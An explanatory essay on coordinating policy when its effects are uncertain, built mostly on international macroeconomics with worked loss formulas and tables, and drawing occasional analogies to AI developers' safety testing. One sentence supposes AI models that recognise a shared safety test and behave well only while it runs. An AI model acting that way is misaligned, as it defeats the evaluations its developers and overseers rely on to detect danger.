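# Coordinated policy when its effects are uncertain: from international economics to AI safety measures

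## What coordination means and how a policy's effects can be unknown

Policy coordination means that parties whose actions affect one another agree to set some of those actions jointly. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s and 1980s for national governments, since one country's interest rates, taxes and public spending change output and prices in other countries. The same reasoning extends to companies, including frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models of their time. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One developer's choices about testing, security and release change the risks that the others face, and nobody can say with confidence how much a given safety measure will help.

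It is easy to show that parties benefit from an agreement when they know what their policies do. Uncertainty about those effects can shrink the gain, increase it or turn it into a loss, depending on what the parties don't know.

"Coordination" has a loose and a strict definition. Jacob Frenkel, as research director of the International Monetary Fund, adopted Wallich's loose one: "a significant modification of national policies in recognition of international economic interdependence". Jeffrey Frankel (1988), in *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, uses a stricter one, in which two or more countries agree on a package of policy changes that none of them would make alone, and each expects to be better off with the package than if all had acted independently. Exchanging information does not count as coordination under this definition, though it may be worth doing.

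### Why parties acting alone miss the best outcome

Meyer, Doyle and colleagues (2002) give a standard case in *International Coordination of Macroeconomic Policies*. A fall in productivity pushes up inflation in two identical countries. Each central bank tightens monetary policy, which strengthens its currency and makes its imports cheaper. But one currency can rise only if the other falls, so each country's tightening raises the other's import prices and inflation, and the other tightens further in response. Neither currency ends up stronger, and both countries have slowed their economies more than they would have if they had acted together.

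When a policy helps the neighbour, each party instead does too little. A government that spends its way out of a slump raises demand for its neighbours' exports, but it alone takes on the trade deficit and the debt. Britain and Sweden tried this in 1974, during a world recession, and later had to reverse the policy. Oudiz and Sachs (1984), in *Macroeconomic Policy Coordination among the Industrial Economies*, report one Swede's remark that his country had set out to build a bridge and "ended up with a pier instead".

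The *own effect*, $a$, is the effect of a party's policy on its own outcome, and the *spillover*, $b$, is the policy's effect on the other party's outcome. A party's *loss* measures how far outcomes fall short of its goals, usually as a sum of squared gaps. In *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model*, Frankel and Rockett (1986) add the squared gap between actual and desired output to a weighted squared gap in the current account, which is roughly a country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world.

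Take an invented case. Two parties each start one unit short of a goal, and effort is costly. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their policies, the first party's loss is

$$L_1 = (1 - a x_1 - b x_2)^2 + x_1^2$$

and the second party's loss has the same form. Under *non-cooperative policy* each chooses what is best for itself, taking the other's choice as given; game theorists call the result a Nash equilibrium. Under *coordinated policy* the two choose jointly, here by minimising their combined loss. The *gain from coordination* is the fall in loss between the two. With $a$ equal to 1, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

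| Spillover $b$ | Policy of each, alone | Loss of each, alone | Policy of each, agreed | Loss of each, agreed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (helps the other) | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.46 | 0.308 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| −0.5 (harms the other) | 0.67 | 0.889 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.089 |

Economists usually draw this with the first party's policy on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. Each party's reaction curve shows its best reply to every policy the other might choose. The two reaction curves cross at the non-cooperative outcome, where neither party wants to change its policy alone. The first party's indifference curve through that point joins all the outcomes it likes exactly as much. This curve is horizontal at the crossing because the first party has already chosen its best policy there, so a small change in that policy hardly matters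 to it. The second party's indifference curve is vertical there for the same reason. The two indifference curves therefore cross, and between them lies a lens-shaped region of outcomes that both parties prefer to the non-cooperative one.

The lens exists because each party can reduce the other's loss by much more than it adds to its own. In the first row of the table, if one party raises its policy from 0.40 to 0.41, its own loss rises by 0.0002, while the other party's loss falls by about 0.004, twenty times as much. Neither party will make this change without something in return, but both are better off if both make it.

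### The classical result, and how much it is worth

The study of these choices as a game goes back to Koichi Hamada's *A Strategic Analysis of Monetary Interdependence* (1976), which looked at countries with fixed exchange rates that weigh inflation against their balance of payments. *The Economics of International Policy Coordination*, a 1987 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, dates the start to Hamada's 1974 article, which showed that countries that all want to build up reserves will keep money too tight as each tries to run a surplus.

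This work led to the strong conclusion that an agreement cannot leave a signatory worse off. A party's *model* is its belief about how policies change outcomes, including the size and sign of $a$ and $b$, and the *true model* is how policies really change outcomes. Any party can refuse to sign an agreement and get the non-cooperative outcome instead. A party that knows the true model can work out its loss with and without the agreement, so it signs only if signing does not raise its loss. Frankel and Rockett remark that if the case were this clear, "one might wonder at the stupidity of governments in not pursuing it".

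Even when governments know how their policies work, coordination may bring no gain or even do harm. Oudiz and Sachs point out that interdependence alone does not make separate policies inefficient. A country does not need an agreement if it can offset its neighbour's influence with its own tools, or has enough tools to reach all its goals. Governments that fully understand the economy can also lose from an agreement if someone outside it reacts to it. Kenneth Rogoff found such a case in 1983, and *The Economics of International Policy Coordination* works through it. Fear of a falling currency normally restrains a government tempted to boost output by printing money, but two governments that expand together no longer have that fear. Wage-setters anticipate this and demand higher wages, and both countries end up with higher inflation and lower output than if the governments had never cooperated.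 In a follow-up, *International Policy Coordination in Dynamic Macroeconomic Models*, Oudiz and Sachs add that coordination may also do harm when governments are short-sighted.

Oudiz and Sachs estimated how large the gain is when nothing of this kind interferes. They believed they were the first to try this with large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to economic data. They used one model from the US Federal Reserve and one from Japan's Economic Planning Agency, and treated each in turn as the true model. They took the forecast for 1984 to 1986 as the outcome without cooperation and inferred from it how much weight the American, West German and Japanese governments put on output, inflation and the external balance. Then they computed the bargain that the three would strike. In the Federal Reserve's model, the bargain was worth 0.17 percent of gross national product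 (GNP, a country's yearly income) to the United States in each of the three years, 0.33 percent to West Germany and 0.99 percent to Japan. In the Japanese model, the gains for the same three countries were 0.03, 0.03 and 0.37 percent.

These numbers are small, below the half a percentage point that the two economists mention in their introduction for the United States and West Germany. Their tables come near half a point only in a variant in which the rest of Europe moves with Germany. Thin trade links explain much of the result. American goods exports to the European Community were 1.6 percent of American GNP in 1982. The estimates also depend on the assumption that governments were already doing what they thought best. Charles Schultze objected in the published discussion that even the Reagan administration had come to regard its own mix of policies as a mistake. Trade and finance have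 since tied economies closer together. Blanchard, Ostry and Ghosh (2013), in *International Policy Coordination*, judge that spillovers are sizable, whereas studies in the 1980s often found them small.

The bargain was also complicated. In the Federal Reserve's model, the United States loosened both its budget and its monetary policy, while West Germany and Japan cut interest rates and tightened their budgets. This is a *tailored package*, an agreement that sets a different action for each party. Under a *common policy*, every party does the same thing, and Blanchard and colleagues think this is easier to arrange.

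Oudiz and Sachs assumed throughout that the governments knew the true model and agreed on it. They acknowledged this assumption and said that economists still had to add uncertainty about the model to the theory.

### Three ways of not knowing

A government that wants to coordinate has to know where its economy stands, what it wants, and what each policy does. Frankel finds that all three are uncertain. Even the economy's current position is hard to measure. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the first official estimates of American growth typically missed the final figure by 2.2 percentage points, when growth averaged only 2.4 percent. The effects of policy matter most for coordination, and he points out that governments are less sure of spillovers abroad than of effects at home, especially about whether the spillovers are positive or negative.

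Frankel and Rockett compared eight econometric models, and the results support his claim. In all eight, an increase in the American money supply raises American income. It raises income in the other industrial countries in four models, lowers it in three and has no effect in one. The purpose of an agreement is to manage this spillover, so it depends on the effect that the parties know least about.

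"Not knowing" covers three situations, however, and they have different consequences.

Under *shared uncertainty*, the parties hold the same beliefs and know that these are uncertain. For example, two central banks may be considering a joint monetary expansion. Both know that looser money in one country raises demand for the other's exports but also pushes up the other's currency, which hurts those exports. Both have read the same research, and neither knows which effect is larger. In AI safety, two developers might consider publishing the methods outsiders have used to break their models' safeguards. Publication may help the other developer repair its own model, or it may show attackers how to break it. If both developers assign the same probabilities to these outcomes, they still have to decide how boldly to act.

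*Model disagreement* means that the parties hold different beliefs about what the policy does. Stephen Marris, commenting on Oudiz and Sachs, described a real case. In the econometric models, German budget cuts reduced output. German policymakers accepted this for the short run, but believed that the cuts would raise output within two or three years by restoring confidence and leaving more room for private investment. An American government that trusted the models and a German one that trusted its own view could therefore negotiate while expecting different effects from the same concession. Similarly, one AI developer might think that openly releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model) lets outside researchers find faults sooner, while another thinks it mostly helps people who want to misuse the model. Such parties may still find a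 deal that each favors given its own beliefs, though they cannot both be right about what the deal will do.

In a *shared error*, the parties hold the same false belief. Two finance ministries may rely on one forecasting method and conclude from it that a joint rise in spending will create jobs with little inflation. If factories in both countries are already running near capacity, the spending will mostly raise prices. Similarly, all the frontier developers might agree to use the same test for dangerous behaviour, drop their own tests to save effort, and treat a pass as proof of safety. If models can recognise the test and behave well only while it runs, every developer will miss the same dangerous behaviour.

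A shared error can turn the classical gain from coordination into a loss, as the invented case from the table shows. Both parties believe the spillover is +0.5, but it is actually −0.5. They agree to raise their policies from 0.40 to 0.46 and expect each party's loss to fall from 0.320 to 0.308. Instead, it rises from 0.800 to 0.805. The harm in this example is slight, but Frankel and Rockett often found the same reversal in simulations where governments held rival models.

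Real negotiations can mix the three situations. For example, two parties may be unsure and also disagree about the odds. The distinction still matters because some situations are easier for the parties to detect than others. The parties know when they are uncertain, and they discover a disagreement as soon as they compare forecasts. But they cannot discover a shared error by talking to each other, and only outside evidence will correct it.

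### Cheating is a different problem

Much of the writing on cooperation deals with parties who know what they should do but are tempted not to do it. Meyer and colleagues give an example involving two countries fighting inflation. If both tighten only a little, each gets a payoff of 3. If both tighten hard, each gets 1. If one tightens hard while the other tightens only a little, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. Each country therefore does better by breaking an agreement to tighten only a little, whatever the other does. Free-riding is a related problem, in which a party stays out of the agreement but benefits from the members' restraint.

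The remedies are well known. An outside authority can punish violators, and a party that breaks its word may find nobody willing to deal with it later. Repetition alone can also be enough. Suppose each country keeps to the agreement until the other breaks it, and then tightens hard forever. With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so it does at least as well by keeping the agreement as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

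Frankel places such troubles at the later stages of coordination, when countries divide the gains and enforce the deal. Ignorance about effects arises earlier, when a government decides what to ask of its partners and what to offer them, and he suspects that the problems there may be more serious. Better enforcement does not solve them. In the shared-error example, an inspector who made both parties keep to 0.46 would have held them to the worse outcome.

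## Theory when the parties share the same uncertainty

A single decision-maker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should usually use less of it. William Brainard showed this in 1967, and the theory of coordination under shared uncertainty builds on his result. With two parties, each party's policy also creates a risk for the other, and a party acting alone has no reason to take that risk into account.

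### Why one decision-maker does less

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy is significantly different when the decision-maker doesn't know exactly how the outcome will respond to it. Suppose a government faces a problem of size $T$, such as output that is one percent too low. It has one policy, $x$, and wants the outcome $y = -T + ax$ to be zero. If it knows the own effect $a$, it sets $x = T/a$ and solves the whole problem.

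Now suppose that the own effect is uncertain, with average $a$ and variance $V_a$. The expected square of an uncertain number is the square of its average plus its variance, and here the variance of the outcome is $V_a x^2$. The expected loss is therefore $(-T + ax)^2 + V_a x^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{aT}{a^2 + V_a}$$

With $T = 1$, $a = 1$ and $V_a = 0.5$, the government chooses 0.667 instead of 1. Its expected loss is 0.333, compared with 0.5 if it tries to solve the whole problem and 1 if it does nothing. A partial response is best because risk grows with the square of the amount of policy. The first small amount therefore adds almost no risk, but further increases add more risk and bring almost no benefit once the expected gap is nearly closed.

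Alan Blinder gave a version of this advice as a central banker in 1995, when he said that the authorities should work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, traces his remark to Brainard. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's result to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is best. In the example, if the own effect varies independently from one period to the next, the government closes on average two thirds of the remaining gap each period. The expected gap falls from 1 to 0.333 and then to 0.111.

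The principle applies only to uncertainty that grows as the government uses the policy more. Uncertainty about $T$ gives the government no reason to do less, because the variance of $T$ adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the government does. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty* points out that academic studies often assume that policymakers act as if they were certain, and that this assumption depends on policymakers facing only one particular form of uncertainty.

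Caution can be wrong if a policy works best when the problem is worst. A flood wall, for example, prevents the most damage in the years with the most water. If $T$ and the own effect have a positive covariance $C$, so they tend to be high together, the best policy becomes $(aT + C)/(a^2 + V_a)$. With the numbers above and $C = 0.5$, the government should choose 1, as it would under certainty. With a higher covariance, it should do more.

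### Two parties and two kinds of risk

Hefeker and Neugart (2019), in *Policy Coordination under Model Disagreement and Uncertainty*, put two governments into this setting. In the symmetric version, both face the same problem and hold the same beliefs. The outcome for each is

$$y = -T + ax + bx'$$

where $x$ is the party's own policy and $x'$ is the other party's. The own effect and the spillover are both uncertain, with averages $a$ and $b$ and variances $V_a$ and $V_b$. Acting also has a cost, $c$, which may be political. The expected loss of each party is

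$$(-T + ax + bx')^2 + V_a x^2 + V_b x'^2 + cx^2$$

Hefeker and Neugart also let each government prefer a particular policy level for its own sake, such as a certain budget balance. The formulas here set that level to zero. The two uncertain effects are independent of each other.

Non-cooperative policy is then

$$x_N = \frac{aT}{a(a+b) + c + V_a}$$

and coordinated policy is

$$x_C = \frac{(a+b)T}{(a+b)^2 + c + V_a + V_b}$$

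The variance of the own effect enters both formulas in the same way as the cost $c$, so each party takes Brainard's risk into account without any agreement. The variance of the spillover appears only in the second formula. A party cannot control the risk that its neighbour's policy creates for it, and it does not bear the risk that its own policy creates for the neighbour, so the parties take spillover risk into account only under an agreement.

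Coordination thus has two jobs that pull in opposite directions. If the spillover is positive on average, each party should do more, because its policy helps the other. But if the spillover is uncertain, each should do less, because its policy also makes the other's outcome less predictable. The gain from coordination for each party is

$$G = \left[(a+b)^2 + c + V_a + V_b\right](x_N - x_C)^2$$

This cannot be negative as long as the parties' beliefs are right, but it is zero when the two jobs cancel out.

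With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $T = 1$, $c = 0$ and $V_a = 0.5$, the parties acting alone choose 0.5 however uncertain the spillover is, but the coordinated policy depends on that uncertainty.

| Variance of the spillover, $V_b$ | Policy, alone | Policy, agreed | Expected loss, alone | Expected loss, agreed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.1875 | 0.1818 | 0.0057 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
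| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.462 | 0.3125 | 0.3077 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.4375 | 0.4000 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.316 | 0.6875 | 0.5263 | 0.1612 |

When the parties know the spillover, they agree to do a little more than each would do alone. The gain from agreeing shrinks as the spillover becomes less certain, and disappears at a variance of 0.25. At higher variances the gain returns, but the parties now agree to do less than each would alone. Parties with the same average beliefs could therefore agree to do either more or less, depending only on how sure they are of those beliefs.

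The reversal happens at a moderate level of doubt. A variance of 0.25 is a standard deviation of 0.5, the same size as the expected spillover itself. At non-cooperative policy each party still expects to fall 0.25 short of its goal. A small increase in the neighbour's policy closes some of that gap, which reduces the expected loss at a rate of 0.25 per unit of policy. It also adds risk, at a rate of $V_b$ per unit. The two rates are equal when $V_b$ is 0.25. In general, the parties should agree to do more only if

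$$\frac{b}{V_b} > \frac{a}{c + V_a}$$

so the spillover has to be large relative to its own variance, by comparison with the own effect. Uncertainty about the own effect makes this condition easier to meet. A party that distrusts its own policy leaves more of its problem unsolved, and has more use for the neighbour's help.

The switch comes earliest when the parties don't know the sign of the spillover. If its average is zero, any uncertainty is a reason for joint restraint. With $b = 0$ and $V_b = 0.25$, each party chooses 0.667 when acting alone, while together they choose 0.571 and gain 0.016 each. Monetary policy may be close to the zero-average case, because Frankel and Rockett's models split fairly evenly over its effect abroad. Ostry and Ghosh, whose work VoxEU describes, also emphasise that the size and sign of cross-border effects are uncertain.

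The case for joint restraint also depends on the assumption that $T$ and the spillover are independent. If the neighbour's policy helps most when the problem is worst, it works partly as insurance, which weakens the case for restraint. In the row with $V_b = 1$, a covariance of 0.375 between $T$ and the spillover cancels that case, and a higher covariance makes joint expansion the better agreement. Hefeker and Neugart's model excludes this possibility because its governments know $T$ when they choose their policies.

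### More parties, and a subsidy that becomes a tax

The reversal can also occur with more than two parties. Hefeker and Neugart (2017), in *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Policy Reforms under Uncertainty and Spillovers*, worked out the same model for any number of identical countries considering economic reforms. The condition for doing more together does not change with the number of countries. With five countries and the numbers from the table, each does 0.286 alone. When they cooperate, each does 0.316 if they know the spillovers, 0.286 if each spillover has a variance of 0.25, and 0.222 if the variance is 1. The gain in the last case is 0.054, compared with 0.0375 for two countries, because each country imposes its risk on four others instead of one.

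One of their examples is labour market reform in the European Union. A government often cannot predict the result of such a reform, because the policy is new or has worked only under different institutions. Governments are usually thought to reform too little, because voters tend to dislike reform and some of the benefit goes to neighbouring countries through higher demand for their products. But Hefeker and Neugart show that governments may reform too much if the effects on their neighbours are uncertain enough.

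They support the assumption of uncertainty with a survey by Babecký and Campos, which covered more than 46 studies and 500 estimates and found that reforms often had variable and sometimes negative results. But these results mostly concern the reforming country, and a high variance of the own effect makes joint expansion more attractive. The survey therefore doesn't show whether governments reform too much, which depends on how uncertain the spillovers are relative to the own effects.

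Governments may refuse to hand their decisions to a central body, so Hefeker and Neugart look for payments that would lead each government to choose the coordinated policy on its own. Under their subsidy, all countries pay equal amounts into a fund, which pays each one in proportion to its reforms. For two countries and the numbers in the table, the right rate per unit of reform is 1 when the spillover is certain, 0 when its variance is 0.25, and −1 when its variance is 1. A negative rate is a tax on reforms, and the countries share the revenue.

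They prefer the subsidy to insurance, under which countries whose reforms work better than average compensate those whose reforms work worse. Insurance requires someone to measure how effective each reform was, which is harder than measuring how much reform took place, and countries with good results have a reason to refuse to pay afterwards. But the subsidy is also demanding, because the fund's administrator must know whether the variance of the spillover is above or below 0.25 to decide whether to pay countries for reforming or charge them for it.

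### Does uncertainty add a reason to coordinate?

Hefeker and Neugart (2019) state as a proposition that, in the symmetric case, uncertainty about spillovers increases the incentive to cooperate, while uncertainty about a policy's effect on the party that sets it lowers the incentive. The table contradicts the first claim at low levels of uncertainty, since the gain from cooperation falls from 0.0057 to zero as the variance of the spillovers rises from 0 to 0.25.

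The problem lies in how they apply their own test. They measure the spillover's total impact by how much a party's expected loss changes when the other party does slightly more. Call this impact $\Lambda$. It is negative when the neighbour's policy helps and positive when it harms, after counting the risk. At non-cooperative policy,

$$\Lambda = 2x_N\left(V_b - \frac{b(c + V_a)}{a}\right)$$

Their test is that uncertainty strengthens the incentive to cooperate if it moves $\Lambda$ further from zero. More uncertainty about the spillover always raises $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is positive, the neighbour's policy becomes more harmful and the parties gain more from restraining each other. If $\Lambda$ is negative, it moves closer to zero and the parties gain less from cooperating. The proposition therefore holds only when the net spillover is harmful.

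The second half of the proposition needs the same correction. More uncertainty about a party's own effect lowers $\Lambda$. With $V_b = 1$, raising $V_a$ from 0 to 0.5 to 1 cuts the gain from 0.137 to 0.0375 to 0.009, and at $V_a = 2$ the gain is zero. The proposition is right up to this point, but at $V_a = 4$ the gain is back up to 0.005, because both parties are so cautious that each would welcome more action from the other.

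These corrections matter less if governments like active policy for its own sake. Such governments do more than the problem requires, and the neighbour's policy becomes harmful at a lower level of spillover uncertainty, possibly even at zero. The corrections also apply only to parties that share the same beliefs. Hefeker and Neugart mainly study governments with opposite beliefs, and find that enough uncertainty about spillovers can make an agreement between them possible.

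The claim that uncertainty favours coordination is older than their model. Ghosh and Masson (1988), in *International Policy Coordination in a World with Model Uncertainty*, argued that model uncertainty gives governments an additional incentive to coordinate, provided they recognise that they cannot know the true model, and estimated that the expected gains may be large. Ghosh and Ghosh (1991), in *Does model uncertainty really preclude international policy coordination?*, defended a similar view, arguing that governments can usefully cooperate without first settling on one model.

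In one case of the two-party model, uncertainty is the only reason to coordinate. Suppose that acting carries no penalty and the own effect is certain, so $c$ and $V_a$ are both zero. If the spillover is certain too, each party chooses 0.667 and reaches its goal exactly, so an agreement can't improve the outcome. This is Oudiz and Sachs's point about countries that have enough tools for their goals. Once the spillover is uncertain, neither party can be sure of offsetting it, and each would like the other to do less. With $V_b = 0.25$ they agree on 0.6 and gain 0.011 each, and with $V_b = 1$ they agree on 0.462 and gain 0.137 each.

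If the parties already had something to gain from an agreement under certainty, moderate uncertainty can weaken the case for one, and only greater uncertainty strengthens it. In the first table, the gain falls at first as the variance rises and returns to its original level only when the variance reaches about 0.52.

Ghosh and Masson's proviso is essential in either case. In the example where $V_a$ is 0.5, suppose that the variance of the spillover is 1 but both parties treat its average of 0.5 as a known fact. They agree to raise their policies from 0.5 to 0.545, following the first row of the table. Their expected loss is then 0.479, compared with 0.4375 without an agreement and 0.4 with an agreement that took the uncertainty into account. Coordinating makes them worse off because they ignore the uncertainty about the spillover, even though they are right about its average.

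### Preparing for the worst case

All of this assumes that the parties can attach probabilities to the possible effects. Sometimes they know only the range of effects. A cautious party may then choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad.

Suppose the own effect is certain and equal to 1, acting carries no penalty, and the spillover lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If both parties choose 0.667, each ends up 0.333 short of its goal if the spillover is 0, and 0.333 beyond it if the spillover is 1. A party acting alone can't improve on this, because doing more would take it further past its goal in the second case and doing less would leave it further short in the first. The same is true of the two parties acting together, so they also choose 0.667 and gain nothing from coordinating.

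Parties that average over the range do gain from an agreement. If they consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the spillover has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083. Alone they still choose 0.667, but together they choose 0.643 and gain 0.0013. If the range widens to between −0.5 and 1.5, they agree on 0.581 and gain 0.019. Parties that prepare for the worst stay at 0.667 and still gain nothing from an agreement, although their worst possible loss rises from 0.111 to 0.444.

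Their policy does not change because the midpoint of the range is still 0.5. When each party's effect on itself is certain and acting carries no penalty, the parties balance the worst cases at the two ends of the range, whether they choose separately or jointly. Coordination can help again when one end is clearly worse. For instance, if the spillover lies between 0.25 and 0.5 and $V_a$ is again 0.5, both parties fear only the low value, so they act as if they knew the spillover to be 0.25. Agreeing to raise their policies from 0.571 to 0.606 then lowers the worst-case loss by 0.0025.

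Worst-case choice doesn't require probabilities, but it depends heavily on the ends of the range. In the first example, if the parties decide that the spillover could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the policy falls from 0.667 to 0.5, however unlikely they think a spillover of 2 is. Parties that cannot agree on probabilities may find it no easier to agree on which extreme values to include.

### When the shared belief is wrong

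So far the parties have been right about the average effects, or about the range in which they lie, but they can also share an error. In the first row of the table, both parties are certain that the spillover is 0.5. They would do 0.5 each on their own, and they agree to do 0.545 each. If the spillover is really 1, the agreement raises each party's loss from 0.125 to 0.157.

With a spillover of 1, both parties expect to just reach their goals if each sets its policy at 0.5. The extra effort makes them overshoot and increases the risk from each policy's uncertain effect on the party that sets it. Other errors have different results.

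| True spillover | Best joint policy | Loss at 0.5 (alone) | Loss at 0.545 (agreed) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.149 | −0.024 |
| −0.5 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.355 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 (as believed) | 0.545 | 0.188 | 0.182 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 0.491 | 0.141 | 0.151 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.125 | 0.157 | −0.032 |

The pattern follows from the shape of the loss. When identical parties have quadratic losses and follow the same policy, each party's loss is a parabola in that policy. The loss is lowest at the policy that would be best under the true model, and it depends only on the distance from that optimum. Coordination therefore raises the loss when the true optimum is nearer to the non-cooperative policy than to the coordinated one. In the last row, the optimum is 0.444, which is 0.056 from the non-cooperative policy and 0.101 from the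 coordinated one. If the parties follow different policies, the same reasoning applies, but the distances must be weighted because errors in some directions raise the loss more than others.

The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it does harm. In this example the agreement hurts the parties if the true spillover is above about 0.60, so a modest underestimate is enough to cause harm. But they can still benefit when they are wrong about the sign, provided the true spillover is above about −0.69. If the neighbour's policy does harm, each party is further from its goal than it thinks, so the additional effort is useful up to a point, even though the reason for it was false. In the earlier case with a cost of effort, the same mistake about the sign was harmful because the true optimum of 0.40 happened to be what the parties would have chosen alone.

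The parties also can't judge the agreement by comparing their loss with the loss they expected. In the last row, they expected a loss of 0.182 and got 0.157, so they would probably call the agreement a success, but without it the loss would have been 0.125. If the true spillover is 0, the agreement helps them more than they expected, even though their loss is 0.355, nearly twice what they expected.

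Parties that share a false belief will act on it whether or not they coordinate, so refusing to coordinate does not protect them from the error. *Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination* (1988), an International Monetary Fund working paper, argues that active policy may cause large losses, with or without coordination, if policymakers believe in the wrong model and do not learn.

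The parties can, however, write an agreement that tolerates more error. Holtham and Hughes Hallett, in *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty*, proposed that governments choose their model and policies together, to protect the gains from coordination against errors in the model. They had calculated coordinated policies with ten econometric models and found that both the policies and the gains were quite sensitive to the choice of model.

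The parties can get some protection by agreeing to a smaller increase. If those in the example agree on 0.52 instead of 0.545, their expected gain falls by about a third, from 0.0057 to 0.0039, but the agreement is harmless up to a true spillover of about 0.66 instead of 0.60. Even smaller increases can raise this limit only to about 0.71. Above that value, the best joint policy is lower than what the parties would do alone, so any agreement to do more makes them worse off.

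## Theory when the parties believe different things

Frankel and Rockett argue that two governments with different models of what their policies do can usually agree on a package of policy changes that each expects to benefit from. They add that this package can easily do harm, because the true model may differ from both of theirs.

### Why parties that disagree can still make a deal

In the basic case, the United States and Europe each have one policy tool, the money supply, and two targets, output and the current account. Neither can reach both targets alone. Each government uses its own model to predict its own results. The two can reach a non-cooperative outcome without sharing a model, because each only needs to observe the other's policy.

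At that outcome, as before, each government expects a small change in its own policy to cost it almost nothing, while a small change in the other's policy does matter to it. If the two policies change by small amounts $\Delta x_1$ and $\Delta x_2$, the losses change by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x_2}\,\Delta x_2 \qquad\qquad \Delta L_2 = \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x_1}\,\Delta x_1$$

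Party 1 works out the first slope from its own model, and party 2 works out the second from its own. Each can therefore move its policy in the direction the other wants, and both expect to gain, whatever their models are. The exception is a party that sees no benefit in a small change to the other's policy, perhaps because it already has enough tools to reach all its goals.

In the invented case from the first section, with an own effect of 1, suppose party 1 believes that the spillover $b$ is +0.5 in both directions, and party 2 believes that it is −0.5 in both directions. Acting alone, party 1 chooses 0.353 and party 2 chooses 0.588. Party 1 would like party 2 to do more, because it thinks party 2's policy helps. Party 2 would like party 1 to do less, because it thinks party 1's policy does harm. They could agree on 0.30 for party 1 and 0.65 for party 2. Party 1 then expects its loss to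 fall from 0.249 to 0.231, and party 2 expects its loss to fall from 0.692 to 0.673, because each expects to gain more from the other's change than it loses from its own.

Frankel and Rockett see some truth in what most people would expect, that disagreement makes a deal harder. Even if both parties like a deal, they may find it harder to agree on how to enforce it. If enforcement is expensive and one party thinks the gains are small, it will not pay its share. They cite Richard Cooper's history of public health, in which proposals for international cooperation began early in the nineteenth century, but countries did not cooperate until about 1900, when they agreed on how diseases spread.

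### Why the deal can do harm

Both parties judged the deal by their own models. The table gives the actual losses for three values of the true spillover.

| True spillover | Party 1, alone | Party 1, agreed | Party 2, alone | Party 2, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (party 1 is right) | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.401 | 0.463 |
| 0 | 0.543 | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| −0.5 (party 2 is right) | 1.010 | 1.141 | 0.692 | 0.673 |

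As in the classical result, a party whose model is true always gains, but here the other party loses more than the first one gains. If the truth lies halfway between the two models, the spillover is zero and both parties lose. Each should then set its policy at 0.5, but party 1 was already doing too little and party 2 too much, and the deal moves both further from 0.5. No spillover that is the same in both directions makes both parties better off under this deal.

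Frankel and Rockett write that coordination could lower welfare "as easily as raise it". The theory shows only that harm is possible, and how likely it is depends on how accurate the parties' beliefs are. A small policy change helps a party if it moves policy toward the true optimum and hurts if it moves policy away. If the parties' beliefs were unrelated to where the true optimum lies, the chance of harm would be about one half. Parties whose models contain some truth should do better than that. In Frankel and Rockett's simulations of monetary agreements, the United States gained in somewhat more than half of the combinations of models.

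Frankel and Rockett point out that both propositions hold even when the parties want exactly the same thing but disagree about the facts, as a central bank and a finance ministry in one country might. Each may favour a package because its own model predicts that the country will benefit, yet the country may end up worse off.

The parties may go on disagreeing even after they exchange information, if they start from different beliefs or lack full access to each other's data. Otherwise, Frankel and Rockett note, they would reach the same conclusion. Hefeker and Neugart add that education, ideology and interest groups can commit policymakers to one view, and that a whole country can hold such a view for generations.

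### Opposite views and a single policy for both

In Hefeker and Neugart's model, governments with opposite views may find no agreement that both prefer to acting alone, unless they are uncertain enough about the spillovers. This result seems to contradict the first proposition.

They study two governments that disagree about the sign of every effect. The first expects each country's policy to have an effect of $a$ at home and $b$ abroad, and the second expects $-a$ and $-b$. European disputes about public spending resemble this case. France has wanted Germany to spend more because it expects the whole region to benefit, while Germany has feared that loose budgets push up interest rates and spread the risk of insolvency.

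When the governments have no preferred policy level for its own sake, the first chooses

$$x = \frac{aT}{a(a-b) + c + V_a}$$

and the second chooses the same amount with the opposite sign. As before, $T$ is the size of the problem, $c$ is the cost of acting, and $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the variances of the own effect and the spillover. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $T = 1$, $V_a = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, the first government acts at +1 and the second at −1. One might be expanding its budget while the other cuts. Each expects its own policy to solve its whole problem and the other's policy to bring half of the problem back. Each therefore expects a loss of $0.75 + V_b$, of which 0.25 comes from the remaining gap, 0.5 from the risk in its own policy and $V_b$ from the risk in the other's.

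Hefeker and Neugart then assume that cooperation means choosing one common policy for both countries. If the governments have equal weight, their views cancel out and the common policy is zero. This leaves each country's problem unreduced, with a loss of 1, which is better than acting alone only if $V_b$ is above 0.25. From this they conclude that uncertainty about spillovers can substitute for agreeing on a model.

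The requirement is much higher if one government imposes its own view, as Hefeker and Neugart suggest colonisers did on their colonies. With the same numbers, the weaker government would accept the stronger one's favourite common policy only if $V_b$ were above 1.75.

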